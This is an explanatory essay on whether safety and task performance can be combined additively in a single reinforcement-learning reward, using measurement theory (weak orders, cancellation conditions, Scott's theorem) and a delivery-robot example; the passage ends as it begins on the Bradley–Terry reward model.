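# When safety and task performance can be measured on one reward scale

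## What does it mean to put safety and task performance on one reward scale?

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring higher rewards. Engineers use this method on robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots. Designers nearly always want the system both to do its task well and to avoid hurting anyone. The training algorithm takes only a single number, so they usually score task performance and safety separately and add the scores.

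Whether safety and task scores can legitimately be added together depends on what the designers prefer. Measurement theory covers which patterns of preference a sum can reproduce. Its results apply directly to reward functions, because a reward function is a set of numbers meant to represent somebody's preferences.

### From reward to behaviour

For example, someone might compare a delivery robot's runs along a pavement on two attributes. The safety attribute is how much clearance the robot keeps from pedestrians (narrow, medium or wide), and the performance attribute is when it arrives (late, on time or early). A run therefore has nine possible outcomes, from narrow and late to wide and early.

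The standard mathematical description of the robot's job is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states (where the robot is, how fast it is going, where the people are), actions (steer, brake, accelerate), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training is a search for a good policy.

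A good policy, in this framework, is one with a high expected return. The return is the total reward from now on, usually with a discount on later rewards:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a delivery bonus of 10 counts for 8.1 if it comes on the third step and about 1.35 if it comes on the twentieth, so discounting favours early arrival even without a reward term for punctuality. Because streets are unpredictable, the same policy brings different returns on different days. The algorithm therefore works with the expected return, which is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

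A state can be a long list of sensor readings, but the reward at each step is a scalar, a single number. The computer scientist Richard Sutton generalised this practice in the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a scalar reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) specifies the requirements that preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it.

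### Measurement starts from comparisons

We can use a balance to find which of two parcels is heavier. After comparing every pair, we can look for numbers such that the heavier parcel always gets the larger one. In the representational view of measurement, we start with comparisons like these and assign numbers that preserve them. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, describes this assignment as a structure-preserving map from the things compared to the real numbers. A representation theorem establishes that such a map exists, given certain assumptions about the comparisons. The term comes from wider mathematics. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) illustrates it with rotations of the plane, which two-by-two matrices can represent because multiplying the matrices corresponds to performing one rotation after another.

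Once some numbers work, others will too. Which changes to the numbers leave the comparisons intact? The answer fixes the type of scale.

Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. Only their order means anything, so the labels 1, 2, 3 could be replaced with 1, 5, 90 or any other increasing numbers. Perrier's AI example is a leaderboard, which shows that one model is better than another but not by how much.

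Celsius temperature is an interval scale. Its values can be multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by another constant, and equal gaps will stay equal. Converting to Fahrenheit does this, turning 10, 20 and 30 degrees into 50, 68 and 86. The conversion doesn't preserve ratios, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50.

Weight is measured on a ratio scale, which has a true zero. The only way to rescale weights without losing information is to multiply them by a positive constant, as when converting kilograms to pounds. A four-kilogram parcel is therefore twice as heavy as a two-kilogram one in either unit. Training time and energy use are also measured on ratio scales.

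Scale type matters here because adding scores requires more than knowing their order. Suppose the robot's designers label the three clearances 1, 2 and 3, from narrowest to widest, and the three arrivals 1, 2 and 3, from latest to earliest, then add the labels. A wide, late run and a narrow, early one both score 4. Now suppose they relabel the clearances 1, 2 and 10. The runs and the order of the clearances are the same, but the wide, late run now scores 11 while the other still scores 4. Someone who knows only that wider is better and earlier is better has no grounds for calling the runs equal or for preferring the wide, late one.

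Adding weights has a physical counterpart, because two parcels in one pan weigh the sum of their separate weights. Clearance and arrival time can't be physically combined, so adding them is meaningful only if the sum is derived from comparisons between whole runs, such as a late run with medium clearance and an on-time run with narrow clearance. Additive conjoint measurement does this, and Perrier suggests it for AI properties that involve a trade-off, such as performance against efficiency.

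### Three separate questions

Talk of putting safety and performance "on one scale" can mean any of the following.

1. Does any single number rank the outcomes as the designers rank them?
2. Is that number a safety score plus a performance score?
3. Does the expected total of the number over time rank policies as the designers rank them?

Adding safety to performance combines different attributes of one outcome. Adding up rewards to get a return combines rewards across time, and taking the expectation then averages across possible futures. The two sums are easy to confuse, partly because both involve addition, but a designer can be justified in using either one without being justified in using the other.

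Scoring the nine outcomes on one scale requires only that the designers' preferences form a weak order, meaning that they can rank every pair (ties allowed) and that the ranking has no cycles. If they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no scores can match those preferences, because each score would have to be larger than the next all the way round. *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (Fishburn, 1970) shows how to construct the scores for any weak order on a list of outcomes. Tied outcomes are grouped together, and the first group gets 0. Each later group gets a higher number than all those assigned so far if it is better than every earlier group, a lower number if it is worse than every earlier group, and otherwise a fraction between the numbers of the groups ranked just above and below it. There is always a fraction between two different numbers, so this works even for an endless list.

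Putting a complete and transitive ranking on one numerical scale can fail when outcomes vary continuously, say with clearance in exact metres and arrival in exact seconds, because no list contains them all. The economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that, roughly, a continuous numerical function can represent any preference that is complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity means that if one run is strictly better than another, it stays better after small enough changes to either. Fishburn also gives the exact condition for any numerical representation, continuous or not: the preference must be complete and transitive (a weak order), and some countable set of outcomes must contain, for every two unequally ranked outcomes, one that ranks between them or ties with one of them. The classic preference that fails this condition is absolute priority for safety, where the tiniest gain in clearance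 outweighs any delay.

For most practical purposes, the weak order is the hardest requirement to meet. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that the reward hypothesis therefore excludes goals whose parts a person cannot compare. Fishburn describes a more everyday problem. Someone thinks $1,000 is about the right grant for a project. They prefer $955 to $950 but have no sure preference between either amount and $1,080. If "no sure preference" counts as a tie, then $1,080 ties with both $950 and $955, which do not tie with each other, and no assignment of numbers can reproduce that pattern.

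Where the number does exist, it is only ordinal. Any relabelling that keeps the order serves equally well.

A single number can represent a person's preferences even when it can't be split into a sum of separate scores. In Fishburn's simplest example, a person who likes variety ranks plans for two nights' dinners, from worst to best, as chicken both nights, steak both nights, chicken then steak, and steak then chicken. The numbers 1 to 4 represent this ranking perfectly, but adding a score for tonight to a score for tomorrow can't reproduce it. The person prefers steak tonight if tomorrow's dinner is chicken, and chicken tonight if tomorrow's is steak, so steak's score for tonight would have to be both higher and lower than chicken's.

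Trouble can arise even without a preference flip like this, when wider is always better and earlier is always better. A three-by-three example from Fishburn shows why. He gives only the numbers, so the scores are repeated here with the robot's labels.

| | Late | On time | Early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Medium | 4 | 14 | 42 |
| Wide | 6 | 36 | 258 |

Every row rises to the right and every column rises downwards, so more clearance and earlier arrival are improvements throughout. Suppose all the same that some safety score s and performance score p add up to this ranking. The table has two ties. Medium and late ties with narrow and on time, and narrow and early ties with wide and late:

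s(medium) + p(late) = s(narrow) + p(on time)

s(narrow) + p(early) = s(wide) + p(late)

Add the two lines and cancel what appears on both sides:

s(medium) + p(early) = s(wide) + p(on time)

For the sum to work, the two runs in the last line would have to tie, but the table gives them 42 and 36. Relabelling the scores cannot fix this, because the argument used only two ties and one strict preference. The cancellation conditions of measurement theory are general tests for such contradictions.

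If the designers' ranking looks like this table, an engineer cannot reproduce it by using separate graders for clearance and arrival and adding their scores, whatever the weights and however each score is rescaled first. The right reward is still a scalar, but the engineer has to compute it from clearance and arrival together.

A formula without a plus sign may also be equivalent to a sum for ranking purposes. Suppose the clearances score 1, 2 and 4, the arrivals score 1, 3 and 9, and each run's score is the product of the two. Taking logarithms keeps the ranking of all nine runs and turns each product into a sum of a safety part and a performance part. The test is whether some order-preserving transformation of the score is such a sum.

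The multiplied scores, their logarithms, and minus one divided by the product all put the nine runs in the same order, but they rank policies differently by expected total. For example, a steady policy always produces a medium, on-time run, while an erratic policy produces a wide, early run half the time and a narrow, late run the other half. On the multiplied scores, the erratic policy averages 18.5 and the steady one 6. On the logarithms, they tie exactly, at about 1.79. On minus one divided by the product, the steady policy scores higher, at about −0.17 against −0.51.

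The designers' ranking of outcomes cannot settle which verdict is right. They must also decide how to weigh risk, which here means deciding whether frequent excellent runs make up for squeezing past people on the others. If they add up rewards step by step, they also need a view about how to combine outcomes over time. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) finds that cumulative reward can represent preferences only when they satisfy an additivity axiom as well as the usual axioms for gambles.

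### A weighted sum in practice

David Silver, Richard Sutton and two colleagues have argued that maximising a scalar reward is enough to produce intelligence in general. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to them, quotes their remark that such a reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". The remark is correct, but a weighted combination, which is what engineers tend to write down, can't necessarily represent whatever the designers want.

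Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) is a recent example. The model answers questions about text and images, and the lab trained it for general ability first and then for safety, values and general ability together. The reward has four parts:

Total reward = w₁ × visual focus + w₂ × helpful + w₃ × format + w₄ × task-aware

The visual-focus part rewards attention to the relevant elements of an image, and the format part rewards giving the reasoning before the answer. The helpful part rewards accurate answers to harmless questions and caution with risky ones. The task-aware part penalises harmful output, but it also covers factual accuracy and instruction-following. Safety is therefore not scored separately, but together with performance in two of the four parts. The lab set the weights to "comparable scales" so that no part would dominate the training signal. That is a sensible engineering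 reason, but it leaves open how much helpfulness the designers would give up to avoid one harmful answer.

The finished model improved on its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, by an average of 46.54% on safety benchmarks and 13.45% on seven general ones. These gains are hard to attribute to the summed reward, because training also included supervised learning on worked reasoning and several later stages. Even if the summed reward caused them, they would not show that the designers' preferences are additive. Any ranking that favours more of both attributes will place a model that improves on both above its base model, whether or not the ranking is a sum. The form of the reward starts to matter when improving one attribute means giving up some of the other.

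Shanghai AI Lab faced a conflict of this kind later in the same training, between getting answers right and having reliable confidence in them. It reports that setting their relative weights by hand typically fails to keep training stable. Instead, it set a minimum of 0.9 for the confidence measure and had the algorithm raise the weight on confidence whenever the measure fell below that.

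## Which ordinal conditions let preferences be written as a sum?

Adding a safety score to a performance score is legitimate when some pair of scores reproduces the designers' ranking. In symbols, the designers must find run (a, x) at least as good as run (b, y) exactly when

s(a) + p(x) ≥ s(b) + p(y)

Here a and b are clearances, x and y are arrival times, s is the safety score and p is the performance score. Nobody can try every possible pair of scores, so measurement theorists looked for ordinal conditions on the ranking, meaning conditions that depend only on which of two runs is better.

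Gerard Debreu published the first such theorem in 1960, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (reprinted 1983). Duncan Luce and John Tukey gave an algebraic version in 1964, which David Krantz, Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky developed in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971).

### Conditions that every sum meets

Four of the conditions are necessary, meaning they hold whenever a sum fits the ranking. One is that the ranking is a weak order, because the totals are numbers, and comparing them ranks every pair of runs without cycles.

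Single cancellation is another condition that a sum requires. Suppose the designers find (a, x) at least as good as (b, x), where both runs have arrival time x. Then s(a) + p(x) ≥ s(b) + p(x), so s(a) ≥ s(b), and clearance a must be at least as good as clearance b at every other arrival time too. The same holds for two arrival times at a fixed clearance. Fishburn's diner wants steak tonight only if tomorrow's dinner is chicken, and such preferences violate this condition.

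Double cancellation involves three levels of each attribute. Suppose that (a, y) is at least as good as (b, x), and that (b, z) is at least as good as (c, y). If a sum fits, then

s(a) + p(y) ≥ s(b) + p(x)

s(b) + p(z) ≥ s(c) + p(y)

Add the two lines. Both s(b) and p(y) appear on each side, so they cancel:

s(a) + p(z) ≥ s(c) + p(x)

The designers must therefore find (a, z) at least as good as (c, x). When all three comparisons are ties, this requirement is the Thomsen condition, which Fishburn's table of tied clearances and arrivals violates.

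The Archimedean condition is that no standard sequence goes on forever between two fixed levels. In a standard sequence of ever earlier arrival times, each step makes up for the same fixed loss of clearance. If a sum fits, every step adds the same positive amount to p, so only finitely many steps can fit between any two arrival times. Absolute priority for safety satisfies the condition trivially, because no earlier arrival ever exactly makes up for a loss of clearance, so there are no standard sequences. It instead violates solvability, one of the further assumptions in the theorem below.

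### The theorem for two attributes

The four conditions alone do not guarantee that preferences can be written as a sum. The theorem's proof also requires two structural assumptions, though some preferences can be written as a sum without satisfying them.

The first condition is solvability. If a narrow run would be better than another run when it arrives at 2:00 but worse when it arrives at 2:30, restricted solvability requires that some arrival time in between make the two equally good. A sum does not require this, since scores can fit a table of nine runs without any ties.

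Unrestricted solvability is much stronger than restricted solvability, because it requires a match for every run, however bad. *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, Bouyssou and Pirlot's survey of these methods for decisions with multiple criteria, gives the example of a firm that cares about profit and its public image. Under unrestricted solvability, a high enough profit would make investing in cocaine exactly as attractive to the firm as an ordinary software project. Restricted solvability allows the firm to reject the cocaine investment however high the profit.

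The second structural assumption is that both attributes matter. The designers must prefer one clearance to another at some arrival time, and one arrival time to another at some clearance. If they did not care when the robot arrived, their preferences could still be written as a sum, with p equal to zero throughout, but the proof could not use arrival times to measure clearance.

Bouyssou and Pirlot state that, if both attributes matter and restricted solvability holds for each, preferences have an additive representation if and only if they form a weak order that satisfies single cancellation, the Thomsen condition and the Archimedean condition. The scores are then unique apart from their zero points and a shared unit. Double cancellation can replace the Thomsen condition, because it implies that condition and holds whenever preferences have an additive representation.

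### Measuring each attribute with the other

The proof shows how to find the scores. Clearance and time cannot be physically combined, so a step in one attribute serves as the unit for measuring the other.

Suppose clearance is measured in metres and delivery time in minutes, and the designers can say when two runs are equally good. The reference run has 0.5 metres of clearance and a 30-minute delivery, and both levels score 0. The step from 0.5 to 0.7 metres is the unit, so s(0.7) = 1, where s is the clearance score.

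The designers next say which delivery time at 0.5 metres would be as good as 30 minutes at 0.7 metres. If they answer 26 minutes, then s(0.5) + p(26) = s(0.7) + p(30), so p(26) = 1. If they then say that 23 minutes at 0.5 metres would be as good as 26 minutes at 0.7 metres, p(23) = 2. Asking them to match 23 minutes at 0.7 metres in the same way might give 21 minutes, with a score of 3. The steps are 4, 3 and 2 minutes long, but these designers value them equally.

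The step from 30 to 26 minutes can then serve as the unit for measuring clearance. If 1.0 metre at 30 minutes is as good as 0.7 metres at 26, then s(1.0) = 2. If 1.5 metres at 30 minutes is as good as 1.0 metre at 26, then s(1.5) = 3. Adding the time and clearance scores gives these totals.

| | 30 min | 26 min | 23 min | 21 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.7 m | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
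| 1.0 m | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1.5 m | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The remaining step is to prove that runs with equal totals are equally good. For totals of 1 and 2, this follows from the designers' answers. Four runs have a total of 3, and the answers tie them only in pairs, (0.5 m, 21 min) with (0.7 m, 23 min) and (1.0 m, 26 min) with (1.5 m, 30 min). Single cancellation and transitivity cannot connect the two pairs, but the Thomsen condition can. The designers have already tied (1.0 m, 30 min) with (0.5 m, 23 min), and (0.5 m, 26 min) with (0.7 m, 30 min). The condition then implies that (1.0 m, 26 min) ties with (0.7 m, 23 min), so all four runs tie. The same argument works across the rest of the table.

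The designers must also prefer runs with higher totals. They prefer 0.7 metres to 0.5 metres at 30 minutes, so by single cancellation they have the same preference at 23 minutes. They therefore prefer a run that totals 3 to one that totals 2, and the ties extend this preference to all runs with those totals.

Repeating the procedure with a smaller unit gives scores for the levels in between. Solvability ensures that each question has an answer, and the Archimedean condition ensures that enough steps will reach any given clearance or time. As the unit shrinks, each level's score converges to a definite value.

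Few decision analysts use the recipe, according to Bouyssou and Pirlot. Its questions concern imaginary runs and require judgments of exact equality, which people make less firmly than judgments of preference. Errors also carry forward, so if the first answer should have been 27 minutes instead of 26, every later score that depends on it is wrong too.

Debreu's proof is geometric. Clearance goes on one axis and delivery time on the other, and a curve joins each set of equally good runs. These curves of equal preference, the vertical lines and the horizontal lines form three families. The preferences can be written as a sum if stretching and squeezing the two axes can turn the curves of equal preference into parallel straight lines. Debreu took the test from a theorem by the geometers Gerhard Thomsen and Wilhelm Blaschke, in which six points on the curves must close up into a hexagon. In the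 table above, the hexagon surrounds the run with 0.7 metres and 26 minutes, and the tie that joined the two pairs is its closing side. Wakker (1991), in *Additive Representation for Equally Spaced Structures*, notes that this hexagon condition is weaker than the Thomsen condition.

Debreu assumed that preferences are continuous and that each attribute varies without gaps, instead of assuming solvability and the Archimedean condition. His assumptions guarantee both of those algebraic conditions, and the algebraic theorem also covers cases that his does not. Wakker (1988) therefore preferred the algebraic approach in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*. He also proved that when preferences are continuous, the additive scores are too.

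### A ranking that no sum fits

In the earlier example of the robot with three clearances and three arrival times, the designers might rank the nine runs from 1 (worst) to 9 (best).

| | Late | On time | Early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Medium | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Wide | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The ranks rise along every row and down every column, so single cancellation holds.

Two of the designers' comparisons give up one step of clearance for one step of time, and both favour speed. They prefer narrow and on time (3) to medium and late (2), and medium and early (8) to wide and on time (7). If a sum fitted, then

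s(narrow) + p(on time) > s(medium) + p(late)

s(medium) + p(early) > s(wide) + p(on time)

Adding the lines and cancelling gives

s(narrow) + p(early) > s(wide) + p(late)

But the designers prefer wide and late (5) to narrow and early (4). No safety and performance scores can reproduce their ranking.

This ranking is reasonable, because the designers may accept one step less clearance to save some time but object to a robot that gives up all its spare clearance at once. A scalar reward can still represent these preferences, as it can those in Fishburn's table.

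The ranking would fit a sum of scores if the designers swapped the runs ranked 4 and 5. Clearance scores of 0, 4 and 6 and arrival scores of 0, 5 and 8 would then reproduce the whole order. An engineer who had asked about every pair of runs except that one would have found no problem with adding.

The designers' ranking contains no ties, so it satisfies the Thomsen condition trivially. Bouyssou and Pirlot give another nine-outcome ranking that has no ties and satisfies single cancellation, yet no sum fits it. The Thomsen condition is enough when solvability ensures plenty of ties, but with a short list of outcomes, the version with inequalities is needed.

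### How many rankings fail

There are 42 ways to rank the nine runs without ties so that more clearance and earlier arrival are always better. Six of them violate double cancellation.

In rankings that break the condition in the same direction as the robot's, speed wins both small trade-offs and clearance wins the large one. Narrow and late must rank 1, the worst, and wide and early must rank 9, the best. Rank 2 must go to either medium and late or narrow and on time, since every other remaining run beats one of these. The first trade-off puts medium and late lower, so it gets rank 2. The same reasoning from the top gives rank 8 to medium and early. Of the five runs left, narrow and on time is the worst and gets rank 3, while wide and on time is the best and gets rank 7.

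That leaves ranks 4, 5 and 6 for three runs. The narrow, early run must come below the wide, late one, while the medium, on-time run can go below, between or above them. This gives three rankings, and the robot's is the one with the medium, on-time run at 6. Three more rankings mirror these, with clearance outweighing speed in the small trade-offs and speed outweighing clearance in the large one.

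Mallows and Vanderbei (2015), in *Which Young Tableaux Can Represent an Outer Sum?*, found the same six and showed that the other 36 rankings all fit a sum. A Young tableau is a table of ranks that rise along the rows and down the columns, and an outer sum is a table made by adding a row score to a column score. They also used a computer to test every ranking of several larger tables. Among the rankings that fit no sum, the last column below gives the share that break double cancellation on some three levels of each attribute.

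| Table size | Rankings | Fit a sum | Share that fit | Failures that break double cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 42 | 36 | 86% | 6 of 6 |
| 3 × 4 | 462 | 295 | 64% | 159 of 167 |
| 3 × 5 | 6,006 | 2,583 | 43% | 3,233 of 3,423 |
| 4 × 4 | 24,024 | 6,660 | 28% | 16,432 of 17,364 |
| 3 × 6 | 87,516 | 23,580 | 27% | 60,784 of 63,936 |

The totals match a standard formula, which divides the factorial of the number of cells by the product of one count per cell. Each count includes the cell itself, the cells to its right and the cells below it. For 3 × 3, this gives 362,880 divided by 8,640, or 42. For 4 × 4, it gives 16! divided by 870,912,000, or 24,024. Mallows and Vanderbei's 4 × 4 figures also add up to 24,024, with 6,660 rankings that fit, 16,432 that break double cancellation and 932 that fail only in more complicated ways.

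Six out of seven rankings in the 3 × 3 list can be written as a sum, so passing that test is weak evidence that the designers think additively. Passing a 4 × 4 test is much stronger evidence, since only about one in four rankings pass. Because designers do not rank at random, these proportions do not estimate how often real preferences are additive.

Tables with only two rows are an exception. Mallows and Vanderbei prove that every strict ranking of a 2 × n table that rises in both attributes can be written as a sum. Their proof builds the performance scores from those of smaller tables and shows that a suitable value for the next score always exists. If runs are labeled only safe or unsafe, the difference in safety score can be set to 1, and the ranking then determines only which performance gaps must be larger than 1 and which must be smaller. So a designer with a pass-or-fail safety label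 and a finite list of performance levels needs only single cancellation to write the ranking as a sum, provided the ranking has no ties.

### Scott's conditions for finite tables

Double cancellation misses about one in twenty of the failures in the larger tables. Here is an example, for a robot that can also arrive very early.

| | Late | On time | Early | Very early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
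| Medium | 3 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Wide | 5 | 9 | 11 | 12 |

Remove any one column and the remaining nine runs fit a sum. All twelve together do not, because of four comparisons:

- medium and late (3) beats narrow and on time (2)
- medium and on time (6) beats wide and late (5)
- narrow and very early (8) beats medium and early (7)
- wide and early (11) beats medium and very early (10)

The four winning runs together include narrow once, medium twice, wide once and each arrival time once, and so do the four losing runs. The two groups therefore have the same combined total, whatever scores the levels get. But if each winner had a higher total than the run it beats, the winners' combined total would be higher, so no scores can represent all four preferences as sums.

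The logician Dana Scott turned this kind of counting into a general condition in 1964. It applies to any list of comparisons in which the designers find the first run at least as good as the second. If every level of every attribute appears as often among the first runs as among the second runs, none of the comparisons may be strict. The condition gives single cancellation for lists of two comparisons, and both double cancellation and transitivity for lists of three. The table above violates it with a list of four comparisons.

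By Scott's theorem, as Bouyssou and Pirlot state it, preferences over a finite set of outcomes can be written as a sum if and only if the designers can compare every pair of outcomes and the condition holds for lists of every length. The theorem requires neither solvability nor any other structural assumption. The outcomes don't have to fill a complete table, so the theorem still applies when some combinations, such as a very wide pass and a very early arrival, are physically impossible.

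The drawback is that the condition must be checked for lists of every length. No fixed length is enough for all finite tables, because for any length, some ranking satisfies the condition up to that length and breaks it at the next. For a table of a given size, however, there is a maximum length that could be needed. *A minimal set of cancellation violating sequences for finite two-dimensional non-additive measurement* (Li and Ng, 2016) takes up Fishburn's problem of finding that maximum for small tables. Fishburn's survey *Cancellation Conditions* adds that some failures appear only when a list repeats a comparison.

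The number of separate patterns to check also grows quickly with table size. Mallows and Vanderbei hoped that the patterns from 3 × 3 and 3 × 4 tables would be enough, and they were for 3 × 5 and 4 × 4 tables. But 40 of the 3 × 6 rankings required eight new patterns and their reversals. *A Basic Set of Cancellation Violating Sequences for Finite Two-Dimensional Non-Additive Measurement* (Ng, 2023) completed the list for strict rankings of 5 × 5 tables, which includes 410 patterns that first arise at that size as well as all those from smaller tables.

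The 3 × 4 example also complicates the division between necessary conditions and structural assumptions. Its ranking is a weak order and satisfies single and double cancellation. No finite table can refute solvability or the Archimedean condition alone, because the missing matches might lie at clearances and times that nobody asked about. But together, all of these conditions imply that the preferences can be written as a sum, and no sum fits this ranking. If the designers' preferences do extend smoothly to every clearance and arrival time, they must violate one of the other conditions somewhere between the levels in the table.

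Wakker's 1988 paper similarly warns that an assumption such as continuity, which looks purely technical, can have consequences that observation could refute once it is combined with other conditions. He adds that it is usually unclear what those consequences are. In one of his examples, the observations are compatible with each condition separately but not with all of them together.

### Testing with linear programming

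Engineers do not have to check the patterns one by one. Each judgment about two runs is an inequality between sums of unknown scores, and linear programming is a standard method for finding out whether a set of such inequalities has a solution. Mallows and Vanderbei's program keeps all scores between 0 and 1 and looks for the largest number ε such that

total of each run + ε ≤ total of the next better run

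If the largest ε is positive, the scores that achieve it reproduce the ranking. If it is zero, no scores do.

In the 3 × 3 robot ranking, the problem comes from three pairs of adjacent ranks: 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 7 and 8.

s(medium) + p(late) + ε ≤ s(narrow) + p(on time)

s(narrow) + p(early) + ε ≤ s(wide) + p(late)

s(wide) + p(on time) + ε ≤ s(medium) + p(early)

Adding these inequalities cancels every score and leaves 3ε ≤ 0. Whenever the program has no solution with a positive ε, some combination of its inequalities cancels in this way, and the comparisons in that combination form a list that breaks one of Scott's conditions.

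The program stays small as the table grows. Ten clearances and ten arrival times make 100 runs, but the program has only 20 unknown scores and 99 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking. The number of possible lists of comparisons is vastly larger.

The method also works when the designers have compared only some of the runs. Bouyssou and Pirlot recommend turning each stated preference into an inequality and each tie into an equation, then testing whether the system has a solution. If it has none, the analyst can look for scores that contradict as few judgments as possible, or show the designers the conflict and ask whether they want to revise any judgments. In the robot example, they would have to reverse at least one of the three comparisons or give up on writing their preferences as a sum. If the system has a solution, it usually has many, and these may rank a new pair of runs differently.

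Safety grades often come in a few levels while performance varies continuously, so many applications fall between the finite case and the theorem that assumes solvability. According to *Two Factor Conjoint Measurement With One Solvable Component*, when only one of two attributes is solvable, guaranteeing that preferences can be written as a sum generally requires cancellation conditions of every order. Fine-grained performance data therefore don't generally remove the need for these conditions when safety grades are coarse, although the paper identifies a special case in which single cancellation is enough.

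### Three or more attributes

Suppose the designers also care about how fast the robot is going when it passes someone, and slower is always better. With this third attribute, the theorem no longer requires double cancellation.

With three attributes, a stronger form of independence replaces that condition. With two, independence means only that the ranking of clearances does not depend on the arrival time, and the ranking of arrival times does not depend on the clearance. With three, the ranking of combinations of any two attributes must also not depend on the third. For example, the designers must trade clearance against arrival time in the same way at every passing speed.

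Preferences may be impossible to write as a sum even when improving any one attribute is always preferred. The designers might always prefer a wider pass, an earlier arrival and a slower speed. But they might accept a narrow pass for the sake of punctuality when the robot is moving at walking pace, and not when it is running. No sum of separate scores for clearance, punctuality and speed could represent those preferences.

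If independence holds for every pair, double cancellation follows. In the 3 × 3 ranking, speed of delivery won the two small trade-offs. Suppose the designers also consider arriving on time with a passing speed of 4 km/h exactly as good as arriving late with a passing speed of 3 km/h.

1. Narrow, on time and 3 km/h beats medium, late and 3 km/h, by the first trade-off. The second of these runs ties with medium, on time and 4 km/h. So narrow at 3 km/h beats medium at 4 km/h when both are on time, and by independence this is also true when both are early.
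2. Medium, early and 4 km/h beats wide, on time and 4 km/h, by the second trade-off.
3. Wide, on time and 4 km/h ties with wide, late and 3 km/h.

Together, these steps imply that (narrow, early, 3 km/h) is preferred to (wide, late, 3 km/h), as double cancellation requires. The derivation uses the third attribute to convert a step in arrival time into a step in passing speed and back again. The 3 × 3 ranking has the opposite preference, so it could not be part of any three-attribute preferences that are independent in this sense and allow the conversion.

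As Bouyssou and Pirlot state it, the theorem for three or more attributes assumes that restricted solvability holds for every attribute and that at least three attributes affect the preferences. Under those assumptions, preferences can be written as a sum if and only if they form a weak order, satisfy independence for every subset of attributes, and meet the Archimedean condition. Wakker (1988) proves a corresponding theorem for continuous preferences.

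Testing independence is easier to explain to designers than testing double cancellation, because each question is whether the level at which some attributes are held fixed affects preferences over the others. The number of subsets to test grows with the number of attributes, but when the attributes vary finely enough, independence for some subsets implies it for the rest.

The argument depends on finding two passing speeds that exactly match a step in arrival time. If the third attribute were whether the robot sounded a warning, it would have only two levels, and they might not match the step. Christophe Gonzales gives an example with three attributes, only two of them solvable, in which independence holds but the Thomsen condition fails. So the designers would still need to check double cancellation on the other two attributes after adding a yes-or-no attribute.

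## What sets the exchange rate between safety and performance?

When preferences can be written as the sum of a safety score and a performance score, the two scores set an exchange rate, which is the amount of performance worth one unit of safety. Many pairs of scores produce the same ranking, so designers need to know which features of the scores reflect the preferences and which depend only on how the numbers were assigned.

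In the delivery example, clearances of 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5 metres scored 0, 1, 2 and 3, as did delivery times of 30, 26, 23 and 21 minutes. Adding 50 to every safety score doesn't change the ranking of runs, because every run's total rises by 50. Adding some other number to every performance score doesn't change it either, nor does multiplying both sets of scores by 10. Doubling only the safety scores does change the ranking. A run with 0.7 metres and 30 minutes then totals 2, and one with 0.5 metres and 26 minutes totals 1, although the designers find them equally good.

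The permitted changes are therefore

s → ks + m and p → kp + n

where m and n can be any numbers and k any positive number, the same for both scores. Luce and Narens (1983) classify such scores as an interval scale, like Celsius temperature.

Ratios of steps stay the same under all these changes. Widening the clearance from 0.5 to 1.0 metres is worth exactly twice as much as cutting the delivery from 30 minutes to 26, whatever k, m and n are. However, shifting one of the scores can reverse a claim that one run is "safer than it is punctual".

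A short list of strict preferences leaves more freedom in choosing the scores. In the three-by-three ranking that did fit a sum, the clearance scores were 0, 4 and 6 and the arrival scores were 0, 5 and 8. Clearance scores of 0, 10 and 12 with arrival scores of 0, 11 and 20 fit the same ranking. The step from medium to wide clearance is worth two-thirds of the step from on time to early under the first set of scores and two-ninths under the second. Any fraction between 0 and 1 is possible, so the designers' ranking shows which step is worth more but not by how much. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* (1988) studies when a finite table does fix the scores, apart from the shifts and the shared stretch.

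### Weights need an observed trade-off

Engineers often start with two graders, each giving marks from 0 to 100, and then discuss weights. "Safety counts double" has no definite meaning until they specify the range each grader covers, because the right weights depend on those ranges. Suppose the graders rescale the robot's scores so that 1.5 metres and 21 minutes each earn 100. Equal weights then match the designers' preferences. If the safety grader instead gives 100 at 1.0 metre, matching the same preferences takes weights of 2 for safety and 3 for performance.

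A standard sequence determines the exchange rate, as it did for clearance and delivery time. Suppose the unit is a rise in the safety mark from 60 to 70, and the designers' answers give task marks of 50, 54, 59 and 66. Each step from one task mark to the next is then worth the same as that ten-point rise in safety.

The steps are 4, 5 and 7 marks long, so no constant weights can match them. A weighted sum of the raw marks would need to weight task performance 2.5 times as heavily as safety at the start, but only about 1.4 times as heavily at the end. The preferences may still be additive, but the engineers have to convert the task marks to 0, 1, 2 and 3 before adding. Because trade-off questions are hard to answer, Bouyssou and Pirlot suggest trading against an attribute that varies finely, such as cost.

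### The Bradley–Terry model

Developers of language models seldom ask for trade-offs. They usually show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit a reward model, a learned function that scores answers. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

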